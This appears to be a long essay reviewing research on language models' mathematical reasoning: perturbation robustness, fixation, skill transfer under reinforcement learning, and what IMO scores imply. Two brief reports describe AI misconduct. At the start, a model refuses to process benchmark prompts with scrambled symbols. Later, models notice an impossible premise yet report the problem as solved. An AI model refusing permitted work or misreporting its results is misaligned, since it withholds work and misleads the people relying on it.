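Altering a problem's text without changing the solution method now has little effect on the strongest models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of AIME problems in 13 ways that left the mathematics unchanged. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller open models lost about half. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but largely because it refused to process most of the prompts with scrambled symbols.

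Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, found a similar divide a few months earlier when they added irrelevant sentences to school word problems. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, repairs it and increases its value. The added sentence says that he runs 60 metres in each sprint. Adding one such sentence with a number in it lowered the score of OpenAI's o3 by less than two points, but lowered the scores of most of the smaller models by nearly ten points or more. A solver who uses the 60 in the calculation has chosen a suitable template but put the wrong number in one of its slots.

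Sun and colleagues also deleted the final question from each problem, and the models still gave the expected answer 20% to 40% of the time. Sun and colleagues took this as a sign of memorised templates. But if a story gives the price of a house, the cost of repairs and the rise in its value, almost anyone would guess that the missing question is about the profit.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the method has to change, though with riddles instead of mathematics. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 85% on the 30 real riddles and 51% on the altered ones. About nine in ten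 of their errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, though Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped least and usually switched to the literal answer. However, the models ran without their extended reasoning modes and had to give one answer with a one-sentence explanation. We therefore can't infer from these first reactions how the same model would do on a contest problem with time to check its work.

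*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (October 2026) describes tests in which some problems rest on a false premise, such as a beam supporting a load that would make it collapse. Seven strong models missed a false premise 43 times, and in 25 of those cases they hadn't examined it at all. An older model noted the flaw in eight replies, but in five of them it still gave numbers for a state that can't exist. These counts don't measure how common failure is, but they show that failing to check a premise is a separate fault from noticing a problem and continuing anyway. The first fault persists in recent models that are otherwise good at the calculations.

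### Fixation in people

People get stuck on practised methods too, as in the water-jar experiments that the American psychologist Abraham Luchins ran in 1942. In a puzzle like his, the solver has jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 litres and must measure out 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off 21 litres once and 3 litres twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). After several puzzles with the same solution, the solver gets jars of 23, 49 and 3 litres and must measure out 20. The routine still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is much quicker.

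That puzzle is a same-method variant, so the people who used the long way were clumsy but correct. A changed-method variant would have jars of 28, 76 and 3 litres and a target of 25. The routine gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, while the answer is 28 − 3. Luchins found that practice made people more likely to fail on puzzles like this too. But a solver who ends up with 42 litres can at least see that it misses the target. Most contest problems have no such check, so someone who answers 1/12 to the seating problem sees nothing wrong.

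Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from a German word for a mental set. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) links it to memory, since strategies that have worked before come to mind more readily. According to *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), which draws on research into how people generate ideas, experts are especially prone to fixation because deep knowledge makes their picture of a problem more stable. The physics experts who checked their templates well were working on textbook problems, where the familiar principle applied.

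Something similar may happen in models. *MedEinst* (2026) tested them on medical cases that had been subtly changed so that the correct diagnosis was different. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than weaker models on the ordinary cases, but it was misled by the changed ones 61% of the time, significantly more often than some weaker models. Fascendini and colleagues found that the better the models had memorised a riddle, the better they did on it and the worse they did on its altered version.

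Olympiad solvers also trust plausible methods too far. In IMO 2026 Problem 3, two players mark points on a stick, cut it there and then take turns claiming pieces. Chen describes a common failed approach in which the second player repeatedly takes the two longest pieces and either halves the longest or cuts it so that one part matches the second longest. Chen gives a stick with five pieces on which all 32 ways of carrying out this approach fail, even though making the best-looking move at each step is a standard technique and looks natural here.

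Fascendini and colleagues also gave their riddles to 100 adults, who, unlike the models, did better on the altered riddles (81%) than on the real ones (51%). The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so the remaining participants had no stored solution to misapply, and the result doesn't show that people check whether a solution applies while models don't. Luchins's participants did have a stored solution, and it misled many of them. A fairer comparison would give changed-method variants to contestants who had recently drilled the originals, and count how many wrote down the old solution.

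## How far learned techniques carry beyond the problems that taught them

Controlling what solvers practise before a test can also let experimenters distinguish knowledge of a technique from memory of particular problems. They can't make a teenager forget a book, but in principle they could choose everything a model reads.

### The ideal experiment

Suppose four copies of one model attempt a set of test problems that all need the same technique, such as finding an invariant. The copies differ in whether their training included the test problems with their solutions, and whether it included practising the technique on other problems. The table gives invented figures for how accurately each copy might solve the test problems.

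| | Practised the technique | Did not practise it |
|---|---|---|
| Read the test problems | 90% | 60% |
| Did not read them | 80% | 20% |

Practice raises accuracy on unseen problems from 20% to 80%. This 60-point gain measures transfer, since neither copy has seen the problems before. Reading the test problems adds only 10 points for a copy that already knows the technique, compared with 40 points for one that doesn't. Some of the 40-point gain may not be recall, because a worked solution also teaches a little of the technique.

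The table would look very different for a model that mainly memorised. Practice might raise its accuracy on unseen problems from 20% to only 25%, while reading those problems beforehand might raise it to 85%.

An ordinary test score can't show whether a model had already read the problems or had practised the techniques they require. Suppose a model scores 60%. It may have read every problem without learning the technique. Or it may have read none of them but practised the right technique for two-thirds of them, solving 80% of those and 20% of the rest (2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 20 = 60). On a fresh set of similar problems, the first model would fall to 20%, while the second would stay at 60%.

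Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial model because they can't train copies of it. Nor can they sort problems into the four cells afterwards, because the model's training data is secret and would be too large to search reliably anyway. For common techniques such as invariants, the right-hand column is also empty, because any model trained on a large part of the internet has practised them.

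Researchers have therefore been able to run only parts of the experiment. Fresh contests and altered problems, such as those in *MATH-Perturb*, make it likely that a model hasn't seen the test problems, but they don't show what it practised in training. People with access to a model's training data can estimate which documents an answer depended on. Others control the last stage of an open model's training, so they know what it practised in that stage but not earlier. They can avoid this problem by inventing a skill that the model can't have practised before, but the invented tasks tend to look little like contest mathematics.

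### Which documents an answer depends on

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to delete it, train the model again and compare the answers. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the result without retraining. They worked with two models from the AI company Cohere, which have 7 billion and 35 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For each document x, they approximated

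influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

L(x) is the model's error in predicting the document, and ∇L(x) measures how that error responds to small changes in the parameters. H describes the curvature of the error over all the training data. The product −H⁻¹∇L(x) estimates how the parameters would move if the document counted for slightly more in training. Multiplying this by ∇f, which measures how the log-probability of the model's answer responds to the parameters, gives the document's score, an estimate of its effect on the answer. A positive score means the document made the answer more likely.

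Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million documents this way for 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions required doing two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

If a document influenced the answer to one slope question, it tended to influence the answers to other slope questions too. Factual questions mostly had separate sets of influential documents. The researchers also searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see if they contained the answer. With the smaller model, they found it for 55% of the factual questions but only 7% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions. For all 20 slope questions, however, the larger model's top 100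 documents included some that showed how to calculate a slope, such as a short piece of JavaScript that divides y₂ − y₁ by x₂ − x₁.

In the four cells, a document with the answer counts as having read the problem, and one with the slope formula counts as practice. The models seem to have relied mostly on practice. But 5 million documents are a small sample of the training data, and Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely, partly because the sample did contain many of the answers. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they also found documents outside the 500 most influential that contained the result of an intermediate step.

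These findings are good evidence against simple recall, at least for easy questions, but much weaker evidence that the models had learned techniques. The slope formula is a solution template with four slots, one for each coordinate, and documents that helped with slopes mostly didn't help with the other tasks in the same way. Chollet could accept all these findings and still say that the models fetch stored programs.

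### Harder, combined and changed problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested in *OMEGA* whether anything broader than a template transfers. They wrote 40 problem generators, which are programs that fill the slots in a problem with new values and work out the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on 1,000 generated problems at a time, then tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar problem based on Boden's three forms of creativity.

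In the test of harder problems, the model practises on the two easiest levels of a problem type and then attempts the next level up. For example, it might practise counting the rectangles whose sides lie along the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon, then count those in a regular 12-sided polygon. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at about 30%. Training raised it by 61 points on the practised levels and 53 on the harder level, so most of the gain carried over. In geometry, accuracy rose by 31 points on the practised levels but only 8 on the harder level.

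The gains also faded as the problems got harder. For greatest common divisors of large numbers, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy on level 3 from 6% to 10%. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 unchanged at 3%.

The test of combined skills uses problems that need two methods the model has practised separately. In one case the model practises finding the gcd of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial, and then has to find the greatest common divisor of

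x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4.

The first polynomial factors as (x³ − 1)(x² + 1) and the second as (x² − 4)(x² + 1), so the answer is x² + 1. After training, the model often scored 69% or more on the separate skills, but it gained nothing on this combination and only a few points on most others. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points. Replacing one skill in those pairs with a similar one removed much of the gain.

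The test of changed strategies uses problems that look familiar but need a different method from the one practised. The model practises questions such as how many five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can solve by going through the cases. It then has to count the words of length n it can make from n − 1 copies of each of three letters. Going through the cases is no use for a general n. It is much easier to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of the same letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

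Accuracy on the changed problems was often zero after training. It rose 10 points on one problem type, but only because the model's old method happened to work on some of the simpler variants. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training lowered accuracy on the changed problems from about 70% to 40%, an effect similar to the one Luchins found in his volunteers.

The near-zero result sounds like the strongest evidence against transfer, but I don't think we should read it that way.

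A model that has practised going through cases hasn't practised counting everything and subtracting the unwanted cases, so it belongs in the right-hand column of the table when a problem needs the second technique. Its failure shows that practising one method doesn't teach a different one. Whether a practised technique carries over to new problems is a separate question, and the results on harder and combined problems are more direct evidence for answering it.

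### Teaching models to combine skills

The model's weak result on combined skills may be due to its training, in which it practised each skill alone and was never rewarded for combining them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using skills that no model could have seen before.

One study used 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names. One function, func_16, drops any letter that repeats the one before it, and another, func_15, puts marks around each letter. Applying func_16 to "aab" gives "ab", and then applying func_15 gives "«a»«b»". Applying them in the opposite order gives "«a»«a»«b»", because the marks separate the two a's and func_16 no longer finds a repeat. A solver therefore has to know both functions and apply them in the right order.

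Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small open model, first learned what all 25 functions do. Yuan and colleagues then hid the definitions and split the functions into two groups, one for reinforcement learning and the other for the test.

A copy of the model that practised only single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right, but less than 25% of problems with two functions and almost none with three. A copy that practised pairs of functions solved 64% of new pairs. It also improved on longer chains it had never practised, from 5% to about 30% with three functions and from 1% to 15% with four.

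This comes close to the bottom row of the four-cell table. Both copies knew the functions and neither had seen the test problems, but only one had practised combining functions, and it had practised on functions other than those in the test. The difference of roughly 40 points on new pairs is therefore good evidence of transfer.

The skill of combining functions also carried over to Countdown, a game in which players reach a target by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers. A model that knew the game's basic arithmetic but hadn't practised combining functions solved 17% of three-number problems. Practice on combined string functions raised this to 35%, while practice on single functions raised it to only about 20%. A model that had learned to combine string functions but lacked Countdown's basic skills failed completely. With four numbers, even the best model solved only about 6%.

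The training method mattered too. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the two-function problems, instead of using reinforcement learning, it solved only 15% of problems with new pairs of functions and never more than 2.6% of those with three functions.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar pattern in computer science tasks. A single-step task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting positions from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might add two more steps, deleting position 0 and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Training on single steps improved models' performance on those steps but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. In the hardest tasks, which require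 working along several branches and merging the results, all the models were nearly perfect on single steps, but the accuracy of those trained only on single steps soon fell to almost zero as the tasks got longer.

The same kind of training helps with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of existing problems joined together, then tested them on problems made of three parts. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on the original problems. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 78%, compared with 58%. Problems joined this way mostly test whether a model can keep track of a longer task. *OMEGA* required more, because finding the common divisor of two polynomials takes more than solving one problem after another.

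The structure of a solution matters as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and looked at the structure of their solutions. An expression such as (8 − 5) × (9 − 2) splits the work into two equal parts, while 20 − (9 − (5 − 2)) puts one calculation inside another. After training, the models could use structures they hadn't practised, but they learned the evenly split ones first and remained unreliable when most of the work was in the right-hand part, even if the nesting was no deeper.

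### Does training create methods or select them?

Not all studies find that reinforcement learning teaches models to combine skills. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to do arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 10 under made-up names. In some problems, the model had to apply a list of operations to a starting number and find the result. In others, it had to find the starting number from the result. The worked examples showed solutions that ran either forwards or backwards.

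A model that had seen only forward solutions levelled off at about 60% on longer problems, and one that had seen only backward solutions at about 50%. A model that had seen a random mix of both reached 95% or more, because reinforcement learning taught it when to use each. This is a simple version of choosing a template that fits. But no new strategy appeared, and the model didn't learn to chain problems together unless its worked examples had included some two-part chains.

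Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because Yuan's model started with pairs of functions, which it could already solve some of the time, while Krishnamurthy's went straight to chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to strengthen if a model fails every time.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *RL Grokking Recipe* and found a way around it. They used puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game in which players build a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a programming language for the solutions. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain colour pattern. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

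The model made no progress when it was rewarded only for complete solutions. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed, and then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 training steps the model still solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved all of them. The same approach failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the model never produced a complete solution.

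The result contradicts the common sceptical claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already have found with enough attempts. But the test puzzles came from the same family as the training puzzles and differed mainly in the pattern, so the model may have learned only a new solution template. A further experiment gives better evidence of something broader. Before training on the target family, the model practised on one of two other families of similar difficulty. It achieved nearly complete success after practising on a family that also involved matching patterns, but stayed at a low score after practising on one that treated the colours as binary digits. Related practice helped the model, as it would help a student, though the model still had to train on the target puzzles.

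Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, also controlled the pretraining. Their model learned to rewrite strings of symbols one small step at a time, and then received a reward only for correct final answers. It first became more reliable at the small steps and later began to merge several into one valid larger step, which it reused on other problems. After similar training on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B could find compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before the training. Some of what it learned also worked for a type of simplification that its training had never required.

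Merging small steps into larger ones is close to what Sweller meant by acquiring a schema. It fits Chollet's definition of intelligence less well, because the model formed its new procedures over long training rather than while working on a single problem.

The *OMEGA* result on changed strategies has held up better than the one on combined skills. *RL Grokking Recipe*, which has the same lead author, trained Qwen3-4B to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The model practised skills separately, such as simulating rotating boxes and moving boxes, and then solved 60% to 70% of several kinds of problem that combined them, compared with almost none before training. So a model can sometimes combine skills without a reward for doing so. The paper suggests that this is easier in programming because a solver can join pieces of code, whereas a combined mathematics problem may need a new step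 of reasoning. But the model solved almost none of the problems with qualitatively different motion, such as a ball that starts in a special position and repeats the same path forever.

### When a question needs two skills

Another approach is to test unmodified models on questions that combine skills in unusual ways. Shah and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Assisted Generation of Difficult Math Questions*, started with a list of 114 skills needed for the MATH collection. They had language models write questions that each required two skills from the list, and graduate students checked the questions and often rewrote them. The resulting test, MATH², has 210 questions.

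One problem written by a model is to find the smallest positive integer k such that k³ − k is divisible by both 9 and 10 and the sum of k's digits is prime. Since k³ − k = (k − 1)k(k + 1), and only one of three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, that one must be a multiple of 9. So k leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, and its digit sum leaves the same remainder. The smallest prime with one of those remainders is 17, and the smallest number with digit sum 17 is 89. The answer is 89, because 88 × 89 × 90 is divisible by both 9 and 10. Neither the factoring nor the fact about digit sums is difficult, but a solver who knows only one of them has a lot of checking to do.

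Every model did worse on MATH² than on MATH, and for most of them the MATH² score was close to the square of the MATH score. The table shows six of the 25 models.

| Model | Score on MATH | Square of that score | Score on MATH² |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 85.5% | 73.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 60.1% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 72.7% | 52.9% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.9% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
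| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 62.1% | 38.6% | 39.5% |
| MetaMath-13B | 18.0% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

Shah and colleagues offer a simple explanation. If a model applies skill i correctly with probability sᵢ, it should solve a question that needs skills i and j with probability sᵢ × sⱼ. Suppose there are only two skills, with success rates of 90% and 50%, which average 70%. If we pick two skills at random, allowing repeats, the four possible products are 81%, 45%, 45% and 25%. Their average is 49%, the square of 70%.

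If combining skills were a separate difficulty, the scores should fall below the square. For example, if GPT-4o could combine two skills only half the time when it could apply both, it would have scored about 30% instead of 60%. Taken at face value, the result means that combining skills added almost no difficulty for these models, which is very different from what happened in *OMEGA*. The difference may come from these models' much broader training, or from questions that let a solver use the skills one at a time.

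There are reasons to be somewhat cautious about this result. The graduate students looked for questions that models got wrong and for small changes that would make questions harder, so lower scores were partly built into the test. Ordinary MATH questions may also already need several skills. With only 210 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of about seven points either way. A better check would be whether GPT-4o's score falls to about 47%, the cube of its score on MATH, on questions that need three skills. Shah and colleagues suggest that this pattern might hold but didn't test it.

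Three of the five reasoning models tested did clearly better than the square rule predicts. The rule assumes that a mistake with either skill makes the answer wrong, but a model that checks its work can catch some of its mistakes.

### What carries over to the strongest models

Most of the controlled experiments used models with between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current models. The successes in these experiments are probably more likely than the failures to hold for stronger models. If reinforcement learning can teach a small model to combine invented functions, there is no obvious reason it shouldn't do the same for a larger model that starts with more skills and practises on more varied problems. The improvement in *Composition-RL* appeared at all four model sizes, though it was smaller for the two largest. Whether the successes extend to the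 leading models remains an inference, because their developers don't publish enough detail about their training methods to confirm it.

A model's failure after training on 1,000 narrow problems doesn't reliably predict what a model can do after far more training on far more varied ones. Models have since solved open problems in mathematics, so *OMEGA* isn't good evidence that current models can't combine skills or change strategy.

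Some of these experiments also tested leading models of their time, but those results don't measure transfer, because nobody outside the companies knew what the models had practised. They do show the level of difficulty at which the models of 2025 stopped succeeding. In *OMEGA*, the accuracy of models including OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems became more complex. As the matrices in its matrix problems grew, a smaller share of R1's reasoning went to calculation and a larger share to guesses about the answer. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, GPT-5 solved about 80% of the easiest simulations with several objects but only about 10% at medium difficulty.

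The rule about squares also suggests why a model can improve suddenly on long problems. If a problem needs 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will solve the whole problem about 12% of the time. At 98% per step, it will succeed about 67% of the time. The model could seem to have gained a new ability to combine techniques when it had only become more reliable at using each one. To tell which had happened, a developer would need to compare the model's success on whole problems with its success on their parts, and know which combinations it had already been trained on.

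## What contest scores say about research ability

People outside the AI companies can't make that comparison, so many of them guess from a model's contest scores how it will do in research. They reason that a model that solved hard contest problems must be good at what such problems demand. Since research demands much the same things, they conclude that the model should be good at research too.

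Stored methods that are enough for contest problems may not be enough for research. IMO organisers choose problems that some well-trained teenagers can solve in four and a half hours, so some combination of techniques within a teenager's reach must work. A mathematician who starts on an open problem has no such guarantee. The problem may need a technique that nobody has recorded, or the statement may be false. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* points out that a research problem can take nine years instead of nine hours.

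Some mathematicians have doubted that contest scores reflect research ability even in people. The number theorist Goro Shimura, quoted in *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”*, once taught at a cram school and avoided problems he found artificial and dependent on clever tricks. He put olympiad problems in that category and thought young people serious about mathematics would lose nothing by ignoring the contest.

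### What became of the IMO's contestants

Teenagers who do well at the IMO tend to become productive mathematicians. In *Invisible Geniuses*, the economists Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000. They took each person's score from their last year of competing, then looked up doctorates, publications and citations in two databases of mathematicians. They also noted who had won a Fields Medal or spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour given by invitation.

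About 22% of the contestants had earned a PhD in mathematics. After adjusting for country and year, Agarwal and Gaule found that each extra point, out of 42, was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a PhD, 2.6% more publications and 4.3% more citations. Ten extra points therefore corresponded to a ten percentage point higher chance of a PhD and, on average, roughly 30% more publications and 50% more citations. Points on the hard problems predicted later achievements better than points on the easy ones.

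Medallists with a mathematics PhD also published more than other mathematics PhD graduates, including those from the ten leading departments. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as a graduate of one of those departments. This figure depends on very few people, since only about ten of the 4,710 contestants ever won a Fields Medal.

The medal itself may create opportunities that explain the link between contest scores and later research. *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2018), an earlier draft of the 2020 paper, argued instead that the link reflects underlying talent. The 2020 paper uses "talent" to mean problem-solving ability in the teenage years, whether innate or gained through practice. The study therefore leaves open how much of a high score comes from drilling, the question that matters most for the comparison with models.

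Agarwal and Gaule found that IMO contestants from low-income countries went on to produce 34% fewer publications and receive 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score. They consider several explanations, such as weaker universities and the pull of better-paid careers. Another is that contestants from poorer countries may train harder for the IMO, in which case the same score would reflect less ability. Sceptics make the same argument about language models. Agarwal and Gaule have some doubts about this explanation for contestants, because rich countries presumably have better training camps and materials.

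### Why the link may not hold for models

A correlation describes the group in which someone measured it. Suppose that a contest score is the sum of talent and preparation, that the two vary independently, and that only talent helps with research. For each point by which one contestant leads another, the expected lead in talent is then

variance of talent / (variance of talent + variance of preparation).

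Suppose the standard deviation among contestants is 10 points for talent and 5 for preparation. Talent then accounts for 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8 of the variance in scores, so a ten-point lead in the contest means, on average, an eight-point lead in talent. Now suppose we add solvers who, unlike anyone in Agarwal and Gaule's group, have read most of the olympiad solutions ever published, and the standard deviation for preparation rises to 20. The fraction falls to 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2, and the same ten-point lead means an average lead of only two points in talent.

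Career choice also explains part of the correlation in humans. Teenagers who do well at the IMO are more likely to do a doctorate in mathematics, and people with doctorates write most of the papers. This part of the correlation doesn't apply to models, which don't choose careers. The comparison among PhD holders avoids this problem, and medallists still do better.

Agarwal and Gaule list some ways in which the IMO differs from research: contestants know that a solution exists, have very little time, and can't consult the literature or other mathematicians. These differences are reasons to distrust predictions of research ability based on contest scores, but they don't all suggest that the predictions are too high. The time limit and the ban on consultation handicap a solver whose strengths are wide reading and the patience to make thousands of attempts. Such a solver could do better in research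 than its contest score suggests, at least on problems that can mostly be solved with existing ideas.

### AlphaProof's long proof

Of the four problems that Google DeepMind's systems solved at the 2024 IMO, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the one in geometry, and AlphaProof, which writes its proofs in Lean, solved Problems 1, 2 and 6. AlphaProof took several days. Problem 6 was the surprise, because almost no contestant had solved it. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers for which, whatever x and y are, at least one of these equations holds:

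f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

Contestants had to find the greatest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for such a function. The answer is two.

A person would usually start by collecting general facts about f, such as that it never takes the same value twice. If f(a) = f(b) = k, then putting x = y = a into the equations gives f(a + k) = a + k, and putting x = y = b gives f(b + k) = b + k. With x = a and y = b, either f(a + k) = b + k or f(b + k) = a + k. In both cases a = b. Trained contestants look for this fact almost automatically in functional equation problems, and the hard part is getting from such facts to f(r) + f(−r).

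AlphaProof instead applied the original condition over and over and worked through a long, tedious series of cases. Lean guarantees that the proof is correct. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI noted that it looks like none of the seven solutions in the official guide for graders. He suspects that most mathematicians would expect this approach to fail on most interesting problems. One famous exception is the four-colour theorem, whose first proof needed a computer to check more than a thousand configurations, but somebody first had to find an argument that reduced the theorem to a finite list.

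The two problems that AlphaProof missed were both in combinatorics. In Problem 5, a snail has to cross a board with 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Each row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the top but remembers where the monster was. Contestants had to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing. Trying one column after another could take 2023 attempts.

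The answer is three. On the first attempt the snail walks along the second row until it finds the monster there. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, so the snail only has to enter the column just below the monster. It can get there through the third row from the left or from the right, and the third row has only one monster, which can't block both sides. The second or third attempt therefore succeeds. (If the first monster is in a corner of its row, the snail needs a different plan, which starts with a staircase-shaped path.)

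Hardly any mathematical knowledge helps with the snail problem. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, a 2025 assessment funded by Grok's developer, xAI, Burnham called the problem a favourite because he thought it needed some of the skills whose absence holds back harder research. He would expect more breakthroughs in mathematics and science if AI began to solve problems like it.

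### A forecast and an unusually easy Problem 3

In forecasts published before the 2025 IMO, Burnham gave a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, and a 70% chance that AlphaProof would win gold if Google released its results, most likely by grinding. He gave a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a qualitatively creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6, normally the hardest of each day.

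Experimental language models from Google and OpenAI then solved Problems 1 to 5, so the 5% event happened. He had clearly underestimated how reliably models could write proofs. But Problem 3 was a poor proxy for difficulty that year. Evan Chen, the olympiad coach, rated it 25, or "medium", on a scale that in practice runs from 0 to 50. *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (Chen, 2025) lists only two of the 25 third problems from 2000 to 2024 with ratings that low.

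The ratings are one person's opinion, and in a blog post called *MOHS was a mistake* (2024) Chen advised stronger students to stop using them. They measure difficulty for people who haven't seen a specialised result that would make the problem trivial, which is risky to assume of a model. A problem that needs only a long routine calculation can also get a high rating. Even so, the ratings fit what Epoch AI found when it read the problems and the models' solutions.

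| Problem | Chen's rating | What it took | What the models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | One insight about a triangle | Got there with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | A long grind in geometry | Ground through it |
| 3 | 25 | Trying the obvious things | Took the same route as people |
| 4 | 15 | A fair amount of casework | Took the same route as people |
| 5 | 15 | Trying the obvious things | Took the same route as people |
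| 6 | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Never found the right answer |

Problem 3 concerns functions f for which f(a) always divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a), where a, b and all the values of f are positive whole numbers. The obvious first step is to try particular values. If a and b are both n, then f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)^f(n). It also divides f(n)^f(n), so it must divide nⁿ. Therefore, if p is prime, f(p) is a power of p. Further substitutions of this kind produce most of the solution.

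Problem 1, the easiest for people, was more revealing. It involves n lines that cover a triangular array of dots with n dots along each side. The edge of the array has 3n − 3 dots, and a line that doesn't run along a side can cover at most two of them. If no line ran along a side, the n lines would cover at most 2n edge dots, too few when n is 4 or more. So one line must run along a side, and removing it and its dots leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle. Chen explains this reduction in a sentence, while the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Burnham attributed the models' longer explanations to a lack of spatial intuition.

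In Problem 6, contestants had to place rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and column stayed uncovered, using as few tiles as possible. The minimum is 2112 tiles, below the natural guess of 4048, and no language model found it.

Because these ratings were so lopsided, Burnham concluded that we had learned little from the gold medals. Google had already announced that a model had solved a problem rated 30 from that year's USAMO, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A model that can handle moderately creative problems and one that can't would both probably have solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, so a score of 35 doesn't distinguish between them.

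OpenAI's Alexander Wei, by contrast, said that IMO problems demand sustained creative thinking. This is true of many IMO problems, including the one his company's model failed to solve, but Burnham's reading of the other five is more convincing because he went through each of them. Google had also given its model a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some general tips for approaching the IMO, according to the announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Human contestants prepare in a similar way, but they can't take the collection into the exam.

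The medals did show reliability, since each model had a single submission and Burnham found no logical gap in the five proofs. Researchers need reliability too, because one wrong step can ruin a long argument.

A result can be weak evidence of an ability without showing that the model lacks it. The evidence from 2025 was weak, but research ability was not far off. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that by February 2026, AI models had solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof. In May, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem.

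### Right answers for different reasons

Two solutions that earn the same mark can suggest very different abilities. On the 2025 AIME, contestants had to rotate the parabola y = x² − 4 by 60° anticlockwise around the origin and find where the two curves meet in the lower right quarter of the plane. Grok 4 and other leading models wrote down the equation of the rotated curve, substituted one equation into the other and solved

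3x⁴ + 2√3x³ − 25x² − 6√3x + 40 = 0.

A solver might notice that reflecting the parabola in the line y = −√3x gives the same curve as rotating it. The meeting point then lies on that line, so x² − 4 = −√3x, and the quadratic formula gives x = (√19 − √3)/2, about 1.31. The long equation has this quadratic as a factor, so both methods are correct and earn full marks. But the solver who noticed the reflection knows why the answer is simple, and might use the same idea on problems where the algebra would be unmanageable.

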